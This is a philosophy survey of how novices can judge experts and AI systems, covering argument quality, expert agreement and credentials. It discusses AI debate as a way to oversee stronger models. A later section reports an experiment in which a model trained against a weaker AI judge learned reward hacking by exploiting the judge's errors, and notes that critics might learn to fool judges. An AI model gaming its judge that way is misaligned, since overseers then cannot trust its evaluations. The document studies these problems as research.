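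In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, the researchers allow AI systems at most a weak authority in certain contexts. But they think that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two together can be both an expert and an authority.

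If Grundmann is right that Ramanujan was an expert without understanding, a lack of understanding does not rule out AI systems as experts either. The systems that settled VP ≠ VNP even supplied proofs, and they had no one like Andrew to ask for the answer. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that by intellectual ability they mean more than getting results, since they draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's good intellectual qualities. But a novice who just wants a correct answer has little reason to care about this. A user who repeats an AI system's answers without being able to check them is in much the same position as Max. If the system is not an expert by itself, it is hard to see how adding such a user would make the pair an expert.

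A related dispute is whether people should trust AI systems as they trust human experts. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Boisseau rejects the argument that doctors and AI systems call for the same blind trust because patients usually can't follow a doctor's reasoning and users can't follow an AI system's. Majszak and Sartori reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that comparing AI to experts is meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede thinks that trust in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, can't be reduced to trust in instruments or trust in experts.

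As Boisseau points out, a patient may not be able to follow a doctor's reasoning, but another doctor often can, and might catch a mistake. Lange notes that people cannot follow the reasoning of many AI systems like this. Unless someone can check the output itself, as with a formal proof, trust in such a system has to rest mostly on its past results.

### Should an AI system's answer replace one's own reasons?

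Lange argues against what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that users should replace their own reasons with an AI authority's output. He thinks the objections to deferring are stronger for AI than for human experts, although deferring to AI may also seem more attractive because some systems are more accurate than human experts and never get tired. Users who know that a system is usually right may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who abandons her own diagnosis for an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons for the new one. (This is truer of an image classifier than of a chatbot, which will give reasons on request, though these may not reflect how it reached the answer.) Doctors who always defer may also lose the skill to notice when the system is wrong.

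Lange's alternative is to treat the system's output as one reason among others. In practice, he thinks users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these cases:

- the question lies outside the field in which developers have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
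- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than it sounds, because in all other cases the user defers and their own reasons make no difference to what they believe. Novices would also find the list hard to apply. A radiologist might notice that a hospital is using a system trained on adults to read a child's scan, but the child's parents probably would not.

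Lange accepts that few current systems meet his requirements, which include giving users a way to detect such problems. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can second-guess unusual results. But if two comparably reliable systems give conflicting readings of a scan, then on his account a patient has a reason to stop deferring to either, but no reason to believe one over the other.

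## Does arguing better show that an expert knows more?

When two doctors disagree, or two AI systems read the same scan differently, a natural response is to have them argue it out. Novices often can't, because experts give their full reasons in journals and at conferences, while most people see only the conclusion or a newspaper's summary of the argument. But jurors hear both sides at length, patients can take one doctor's objections to the other, and anyone can ask one chatbot to criticize another's answer. The experts' arguments are the first of Goldman's five cues and may be the easiest to fake.

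### Following an argument and judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways that hearing an argument can justify a belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. For example, a mechanic might say that a car won't start because the battery is flat, and point out that the headlights don't come on either. The driver can see that the headlights are off and understands the connection, so the argument would justify the belief almost as well if it came from a stranger.

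When experts disagree, novices can rarely judge the arguments directly, because too many of the premises take specialist knowledge to assess. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener instead takes the way an expert argues as evidence that the expert knows more than their opponent, and is therefore probably right. Suppose a patient hears a surgeon and a physician discuss whether she should have an operation. The surgeon cites a trial in which patients who had it lived longer. The physician replies that the trial excluded people with weak hearts, and the surgeon has no answer. When the physician raises the risk of the anaesthetic, the surgeon doesn't respond to that either. The patient can't tell whether the physician is right about the trial or how much it matters, but she can tell that only the physician answers objections.

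Goldman calls arguing better "dialectical superiority" and distinguishes it from mere skill in debating. He treats it as an inconclusive sign that a speaker has more information or handles it better. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest that someone has thought about the objections before, but he considers this a much weaker sign because a well-coached witness can reply just as smoothly.

The patient's reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. She first infers that the physician knows more, because that would explain why the surgeon did not answer the objection. She then infers that the physician is more likely to be right. The first step can fail because the surgeon may be tired, or may think the objection too weak to answer. The second can fail because the better-informed of two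 experts is still sometimes wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how weakly success in argument can indicate who is right. Suppose the better-informed expert comes out ahead in 80% of such exchanges and is right in 70% of the disagreements. If coming out ahead has no other connection with being right, the expert who comes out ahead is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If coaching reduces the 80% to 55%, the 62% drops to 52%, which is only slightly better than chance.

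Novices also have trouble knowing which rebuttals to count. In Goldman's example, one expert answers each piece of evidence with a rebuttal, which Goldman calls "ostensible" because the novice cannot assess whether it is a good one. An irrelevant reply therefore counts as much as a devastating one, provided it sounds like a reply. To exclude irrelevant replies, the novice would have to judge what bears on what, which is part of what novices are bad at. Counting rebuttals also penalizes an honest expert who says that nobody knows.

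### Polish can be bought

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer imagines settling a dispute among mathematicians over whether Andrew Wiles has proved Fermat's Last Theorem by having twelve non-mathematicians hear both sides and decide. Brewer thinks American courts do something disturbingly close to this. Jurors who cannot assess the science rely on the witnesses' credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer argues that choosing this way is "epistemically arbitrary", and that verdicts depending on such a choice often lack the justification the law requires. Jurors would have to understand the aims and methods of science to avoid choosing arbitrarily.

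Brewer argues that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people will pay a high price for it. Goldman reports this point and adds that the trade flourished among the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, and is still a robust business in legal systems where each side presents its own case. A lawyer choosing between two equally qualified scientists has good reason to hire the one jurors will find more convincing.

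Jurors may not notice how much an expert knows. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* found that varying an expert witness's knowledge made little practical difference to what mock jurors decided, though they liked the less knowledgeable witness more.

Goldman could accept all this about demeanour, since he relies mainly on whether an expert answers objections. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues against relying on that too, as part of a more general scepticism about the cues. Smooth and superficially convincing rebuttals show that a speaker is familiar with an issue and good at rhetoric, and an industry's paid advocate can be both. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert "every single time", unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

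"Every single time" is surely too strong, but preparation does undermine the inference from arguing better to knowing more, because a speaker may do well by being better prepared. Debate performance may still be useful as a filter, since Levy grants that it separates people who know little about an issue, or argue badly, from those who are more skilled. So a patient has some reason to distrust a healer who cannot answer a doctor's ordinary objection, but much less reason to trust whichever of two well-prepared speakers has the last word.

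The real history of Wiles's proof gives the novice more to go on than Brewer's thought experiment does. In 1993 a referee found a gap in the first version, and Wiles took about a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. During that year, people who knew no number theory could learn that an important objection had no answer, and could reasonably withhold judgement, because Wiles conceded the gap. An admission is an exoteric fact, meaning one that anyone can observe. The cue therefore works best among experts who admit when they are stuck, and less well with well-coached witnesses, who are taught never to do so.

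### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then AI safety researchers at OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI systems more capable than the people judging them. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Developers could then reward the winner in training. The scheme depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

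AI debate differs from Goldman's cue, in which the patient takes the physician's performance as a sign that the physician knows more than the surgeon. Developers typically use two copies of the same model, so neither debater knows more than the other. The judge can therefore learn from who argues better only if the truth is easier to defend. Matching the debaters removes one of Levy's worries, since both sides have equally good advocates, but it leaves open whether the truth is easier to defend.

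There is a theoretical reason to doubt that arguing better always shows greater knowledge. In the more ambitious versions of debate, one AI splits its answer into smaller claims, and a second AI picks a claim it thinks is false. The first AI then splits that claim, and they repeat the process until a claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge therefore has to follow only one part of an argument that might be far too long to read. But this works only if the second AI can find the false claim.

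Suppose the question is whether a thousand-digit number is prime. Quick tests can show that a number has divisors without showing what they are. (A judge could run these tests too, so the example only illustrates the structure of the problem.) A dishonest AI says that the number is prime. It splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. If the number is in fact the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. The honest AI knows this, but to find the false claim it would have to find a divisor, and no known method can do that on an ordinary computer for a well-chosen number of this size. Neither AI knows which claim is false, so the honest AI can only guess, and it almost certainly picks a true claim and loses.

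Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Human experts can face something similar when they are sure that a long argument contains a mistake but cannot find it. A novice who judges the experts by which points they leave unanswered would side against them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes a remedy. One AI, the prover, still splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that claim. If one claim in a hundred is false and nobody can tell which, 99% is a fair estimate for each. If the claims are treated as independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only about 37%, so the argument gives its conclusion little support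 even though nobody has found the mistake.

The drawback is that honest provers need more robust arguments. Many true conclusions depend on a hundred steps that all have to hold, and estimators who gave each step a 99% chance of being correct would lower their confidence in these conclusions too. The method's guarantee therefore assumes that the honest side can find an argument whose conclusion would survive small errors in the estimates. It is unclear whether such arguments exist for most of the questions people care about.

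### Do human judges get closer to the truth?

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped both human and AI judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests, based on this contrast, that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge.

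*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test with people. The team wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight and the imaging of black holes. Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Researchers call this consultancy.

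The researchers analysed judgements from 507 people across five experiments, but the main comparison used far fewer. Among 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100 compared with 58 to 68.

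Guessing would get 50% of these questions right on average, so 57.6% is not much better. It amounts to 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Participants began below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general topic. Scores that start this low would tend to rise even if people changed their minds at random. But 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4 switched the other way, which would rarely happen by chance. So debate probably helped. It is less clear how much better it is than consultancy, because the two groups ended only nine points apart and the debate group started ten points lower.

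Combining judges' votes worked better. The researchers put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate before voting made them more confident but no more accurate.

The experiment does not show which kind of justification the participants gained. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one debater argued that a ban on supersonic flights had restricted a working market, because Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A reader who remembers Concorde can reject the second argument directly, but one who has never heard of it sees two confident speakers with equally neat replies. Carro and colleagues found slightly larger gains among people who started out less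 confident, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

AI judges gained less reliably. Most of them already knew the answers, so they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and only 8% afterwards. (The instructions also asked the judges to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, so this may be obedience more than stubbornness.)

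Even the results for people come from an easy version of the task. The questions required unfamiliar facts but no long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. A superhuman AI's arguments about a new drug could be much harder to assess than a dispute over whether Concorde flew.

### Checking a claim or taking someone's word

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what judges do with an argument. In their set-up, one AI model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. Unlike the debaters in the experiment with human judges, the critic doesn't have to defend a side it thinks is wrong. They compare this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there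 is no critic.

The table gives the results for five pairings. The gain is in points on a 100-point score, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Judge's success rate at solving the task alone | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
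|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points but remained clear. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said, treating it as testimony.

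This looks like support for direct justification. When a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that case, and the failure itself becomes the reason for rejecting the program. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles alone but still made good use of objections to other answers. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, since judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as those who saw the whole exchange. In the successful pairings, they reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Dialectical superiority depends on which side answers the other's arguments, so if judges had relied on it much, removing the replies should have made a difference.

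The two conditions always occurred together, which weakens the evidence because the experiment cannot separate their effects. Where judges only summarized, the critic was no better than they were, so checking its claims might not have helped them. Where the critic was better, a judge who believed it without checking would have scored about as well as one who checked, because judges in those pairings scored within three points of the critic. Believing the critic works for a judge who already knows that it is better. Novices usually don't know this, and checking is useful to them because it doesn't require that knowledge.

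Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also chose tasks on which a computer can determine the right answer, and they leave open whether the same would hold for tasks such as designing an experiment. The judges were also not complete novices. A patient who hears that a trial excluded people with weak hearts may be able to confirm it, but she can't work out how much it matters.

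### Small checks on a long argument

A novice may still be able to check parts of an argument without following all of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies when this is enough. In its model, a person puts a series of small challenges to an AI system and accepts its claim only after enough answers pass. The person can keep the risk of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level if each challenge has a known minimum chance of exposing one, however cleverly the system answers.

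Suppose, for example, that an AI system says that multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Someone can check this without repeating the whole multiplication by choosing a random column *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less arithmetic. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five independent checks at most 1 time in 32. Passing the checks is direct evidence for the claim, even if the person doesn't know how the system produced it or how well it argues.

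Most arguments don't come with a test like this. If a conference schedule has *J* requirements, an organizer who checks one at random may have only a one in *J* chance of finding a conflict. Random checking is very unlikely to find a single false step among a million, as in the prime number example. People also make mistakes when they check, so each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI systems in both roles, and answers that survived questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each human judge only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

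### Training AI systems to win arguments

A persuasive answer is weaker evidence of knowledge if developers have trained the AI system to persuade, and training on human approval can teach a system to persuade even if no one intends it. The harm seems to be greater when no one argues back. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were optimized for persuasiveness. Zhang and colleagues describe 2023 experiments with a lone human consultant, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. They also cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment in which AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

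In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues tested how an opponent affects a model's training. RLAIF works like RLHF, except that an AI system rates the answers. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors (reward hacking), and its mathematics got worse as training went on. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy and stayed close to it for many more steps.

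This is better evidence for debate than a test of finished models, because the debaters had a strong incentive and many opportunities to find the judge's weaknesses. But the critic has the same incentive, and Kenton and colleagues warn that it may learn to fool the judge instead of finding real mistakes unless developers constrain the players. They could detect this because every problem had a known answer. Without one, the judge's verdicts alone would not show whether a critic that won more often was catching more errors or inventing them.

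## How much does agreement among experts prove?

A patient who can't tell which of two doctors argues better can ask ten more. If nine of them agree with one doctor, that doctor looks like the safer choice. Agreement among other experts is the second of Goldman's cues, and a novice can use it by counting the experts on each side, without following any argument. If every doctor's opinion carries some weight, it seems that an extra doctor on one side must always strengthen that side.

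Goldman denies that agreement from additional experts always makes a claim more credible. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Because they all give the same answers, each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person does not make it more credible if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

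### What a second opinion adds

Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion counts. Suppose an expert, X, asserts a hypothesis, H. A novice should multiply their prior odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that X would assert H if it were true divided by the probability that X would assert H if it were false. If X is four times as likely to assert H when it is true as when it is false, a novice who starts from even odds should move to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

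If a second expert, Y, also asserts H, the ratio for the two assertions together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)]

where X and Y stand for each expert's asserting H. The first factor is X's own ratio. The second compares how often Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. The table shows what Y adds to X's 80% in four cases.

| Second expert | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Second factor | Probability of H |
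|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Follows X at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Fully independent, as reliable as X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

In the second row, Y often disagrees with X, but Y's agreement still adds no evidence, because Y is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector". In the last row, the two opinions are conditionally independent, which means that once you know the truth of the matter, knowing one opinion doesn't help you predict the other. Such experts can still agree often. Two good doctors, for example, will often give the same diagnosis because they are examining the same illness.

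A minority can therefore have the better case. Suppose a leader with a ratio of 4 and five blind followers assert H, while two independent experts, each with a ratio of 4, deny it. The six supporters together have a ratio of 4, and the two dissenters have a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16 in the other direction. Starting from even odds, a novice should be 80% confident that the dissenters are right. A novice who mistook all eight for independent experts would be more than 99% confident that the supporters are right.

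For expert Y's agreement with expert X to count, the novice needs some reason to think that Y might have noticed if X was wrong. Goldman says Y may have reached the conclusion separately, for instance by running a different experiment, or may have started from X's argument, looked for objections that X had missed, and found answers to them. Scientists often criticize each other's work, so Goldman thinks a novice may be entitled to presume that they are partly independent.

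The philosopher John Pollock suggested treating experts as independent unless there is evidence that they are not. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties, and novices can know this. He adds that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, their numbers alone would not justify a novice in siding with them.

### Followers who know whom to follow

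Some people who defer to an expert are more discerning than the guru's followers. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) argues that even wholly dependent opinions can add support, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, illustrates the objection with a weather forecaster. People who repeat a forecast may know nothing about meteorology but have good reason to trust this forecaster, because they are good at judging who can predict the weather.

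A person's agreement with an expert can make a claim more probable even if she has no evidence of her own about it. Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or bad, meaning right half the time. If rain and no rain are equally likely beforehand, a forecast of rain makes rain 70% likely. A neighbour who has followed the forecaster's past results then repeats the forecast. She would adopt the forecasts of 90% of good forecasters and 30% of bad ones, and otherwise would have no opinion. Her agreement raises the probability of rain to 80% because it makes the forecaster more likely to be good.

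This is a good objection to the principle that dependent opinions are worthless, but it leaves Goldman's formula intact. Wrong forecasts come more often from bad forecasters, whom the neighbour is less likely to follow. She therefore agrees with about 69% of correct forecasts of rain and only 40% of incorrect ones, so the second factor is above 1. Her agreement also stops mattering once the novice knows how good the forecaster is. Coady himself defends going by the numbers only with qualifications, and thinks research on information cascades contains an important truth behind Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. After a few identical choices, it can be reasonable for everyone else to follow, even against their own evidence, so agreement among many people may reflect only what the first few knew.

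Lackey's reply to Goldman is similar. She distinguishes people who parrot a source from those who rely on it autonomously. Autonomous followers check the source's reliability, watch for reasons to doubt it and compare its claims with what they already believe. Parrots add no support, but Lackey thinks they don't meet the minimum standard for rational belief, so they are not the equals of the experts they repeat. Autonomous followers do add support, even when their opinion rests completely on someone else's. Alves and Posselt give the example of a food analyst who accepts a colleague's finding that a sample contains gluten. She did not test the sample herself, but she knows and trusts the colleague, and the finding fits what she knows about the subject.

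Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts most of these verdicts but explains them differently. He argues that the weight of experts' agreement depends on whether someone who knew how they form their opinions could have predicted it. He imagines a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad always copies her, his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen hers. But suppose that Beth is right five times in six and that Chad checks her answers, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. An answer they share is then about 91% likely to be right, compared with 83% for Beth's answer alone and 96% for an answer shared by two independent students as good as Beth.

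Barnett also explains why a follower's trust can be informative when the agreement is not. If an outsider already knows that Chad has examined Beth's past work and decided to rely on her, Chad's answer adds no further evidence. His good opinion of Beth still counts in her favour, but it would count just as much if he had missed the exam and given no answer.

On this account, experts can be completely dependent even if they have never met. Suppose millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say that a particular chicken is male. One other person uses a different method, also 90% reliable, and says it is female. Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions of people were bound to agree with each other and so count as one. Similarly, if ten doctors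 make the same diagnosis because a blood test came back positive, and all ten would have read the result the same way, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one doctor's diagnosis.

If Beth is strong where Chad is weak, however, they will rarely make the same mistake, and their agreement can be stronger evidence than that of two independent students. If at least one of them is right on every question, any answer they share must be correct. A patient who wants a second opinion may therefore do better with a doctor trained in a different specialty than with a colleague of the first doctor, provided that both doctors are competent to judge the case.

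### Can an outsider tell how independent experts are?

Levy doubts that novices can apply any of this, because science depends on scientists trusting one another. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's part of the work. A biologist accepts evolution partly on trust, and may dismiss a line of research because others in the field have abandoned it. This trust is usually sensible, but it can go too far. The right amount differs between fields, and sometimes between branches of one field, so Levy thinks that only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can judge when there is too much. Dissenters can always say that the majority suffers from groupthink, and a novice has no easy way to check. Counting citations doesn't help, because the majority may be ignoring the dissenters' work either for bad reasons or because it is poor.

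Small differences in how much experts depend on one another can greatly affect how much their agreement proves. Suppose that 100 experts assert H and three independent experts, each with a ratio of 4, deny it. The first of the 100 also has a ratio of 4. If each of the other 99 multiplies the majority's ratio by 1.05, it reaches about 500, against 64 for the dissenters, and H is 89% likely. If each multiplies it by only 1.02, it reaches about 28, and H is only 31% likely. A factor of 1.05 could mean that an expert goes along with the others 84% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. For a factor of 1.02, the first figure would be 81.6%, a difference that no patient or voter could detect.

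This example is unfair to the majority in one respect, since it assumes that the dissenters are fully independent, when real dissenters also read and cite one another. To correct for this, the novice would have to estimate how much the dissenters depend on one another too.

A novice might instead look for outward signs that a field doesn't enforce agreement. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén argues that disagreement about other questions in the field can be such a sign. Researchers who agree on a poorly supported theory probably reach agreement too easily, so they would tend to agree about other things as well. If they still disagree about many related questions, this suggests that they have high standards. Dellsén proves that such disagreement makes it more likely that the evidence justifies the consensus if and only if the disagreement is more likely when the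 consensus is justified than when it isn't. For example, suppose a novice thinks a consensus has a 50% chance of being justified. If 60% of fields with a justified consensus have visible disputes about other questions, and only 30% of fields with an unjustified one do, seeing such disputes should raise the novice's confidence to 67%.

The argument does not apply to disputes about unrelated matters. Physicists' disagreements about whether God exists, for example, give no reason to trust their agreement on physics. The argument also supports only the claim that the experts' evidence justifies the theory, which is not quite the same as the theory being true. If Dellsén is right, though, experts who hide their disputes may be withholding a reason to trust them. In the 1950s, a panel of geneticists advised the United States on atomic radiation. According to the historian John Beatty, whose study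 Dellsén describes, their report gave a common position on how many mutations a given dose would cause but withheld how much they disagreed about the uncertainty and the right method of calculation.

Dissent about the theory itself can also help. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that near-total agreement is often better evidence for a theory than total agreement. Suppose that 51 of 100 experts come to accept a theory, and the other 49 then accept it too without looking at the evidence. The experts are now unanimous, but the agreement of the 49 adds no support for the theory. If a few experts still dissent, it is less likely that the others came to agree in this way. Psychologists have also found that the pressure to conform is strongest when a majority is unanimous and drops sharply once anyone dissents. Scientists are subject to this pressure too. In the early twentieth century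 several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, after the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered them.

Dellsén restricts this argument to questions on which experts could plausibly be wrong, so it doesn't imply that astronomers would be more trustworthy if a few of them thought the earth was flat. Even on open questions, dissent has two opposing effects. In the example with 100 experts, the three dissenters are evidence against H, but they also suggest that people in the field can disagree with the majority, which makes the other hundred opinions stronger evidence. Dellsén's argument works only if the second effect is larger, and novices often can't tell whether it is. They also need to know that the dissenters come from within the field, because a few critics hired by a company would not show how freely the field's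 own members can disagree.

### A vote among copies of one model

A user can easily put the same question to a thousand copies of one AI model and take the most common answer. But the copies have learned the same things from the same data, so they resemble the people who all judge chickens by their strut. Their answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Voting can remove the mistakes this randomness causes, but not a mistake that most copies make.

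Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of them, each copy of it has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 20%, the model has learned something false, and each copy has a 90% chance of being wrong. A single copy is right 74% of the time, and a majority vote among three copies is right 78% of the time. With more copies, the figure approaches 80% but never passes it. If the model is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no, a vote among a million copies has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as a single expert in the earlier examples. Three copies that all agree are also right only 80% of the time. Voting can help more among people, who tend to make different mistakes. This may be why pooling votes helped the people in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment.

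Asking different models should help more, but their errors also overlap. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have produced a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across companies. These models are now old, and the figure may differ for current ones.

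Shared errors also affect AI judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. A user who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's answer may therefore learn little from its approval, because a mistake the two share will look correct to both. An objection is more informative, since at least one of them must then be wrong.

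### What disagreement reveals without an answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents a method for checking AI graders when nobody knows the right answers. If two graders disagree about an item, they cannot both be perfect. If they agree about every item, they could both be anything from entirely right to entirely wrong. When there are many items, just counting how often each grader gave each answer can set a limit on how good both of them could be.

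Corrada-Emmanuel applies the method to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a 2023 set of tests for AI judges. In each comparison, a grader reads answers from two chatbots, A and B, and chooses the better one or declares a tie. The researchers who created MT-Bench chose A 5 times and B 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, chose A 4 times and B 18 times, and declared 3 ties.

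Suppose a user requires each grader to be right in more than two-thirds of the cases where A really was better, and likewise for B and for ties. GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so it can meet this requirement only if A was better at most 5 times. The researchers chose B only 10 times, so B can have been better at most 14 times. GPT-4 declared only 3 ties, so there can have been at most 4. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons. At least one grader must therefore have fallen short, whatever the right answers were. (Corrada-Emmanuel says that any requirement above 46% would fail, but this is too low. If A was better 6 times and B 15 times, with 4 ties, both graders could be right in at least two-thirds of each kind of case.)

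Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, which shows that something is wrong but not what. The counts do not show which grader fell short, or even whether the questions had right answers. For these comparisons, the closest thing to an answer key is a vote among human experts, and on MT-Bench, experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time.

The method also can't detect a mistake that both graders make. In Corrada-Emmanuel's list of the individual grades, GPT-4 and the researchers gave the same verdict on 14 of the 25 comparisons, and the experts' vote differed from theirs on five of those. Someone who had only the two graders' verdicts could not have told those five from the other nine.

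## What are credentials and the verdicts of other judges worth?

Most patients look for a qualification or ask their family doctor which surgeon is good, rather than asking ten doctors for an opinion. They are then relying on someone else's assessment of the surgeon, not on other surgeons' views about the operation. Goldman calls people who judge experts meta-experts, and their appraisals are his third cue for deciding which expert to trust.

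Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. He assumes that authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods the authorities consider fundamental and who know, or at least believe, what the authorities consider the basic facts. A medical degree therefore shows that a doctor agrees with the examiners about the fundamentals of medicine, which is good evidence of expertise if the examiners are right. A college of phrenology could have examined its students just as strictly, and its best graduates would still have been wrong about what the shape of a skull reveals.

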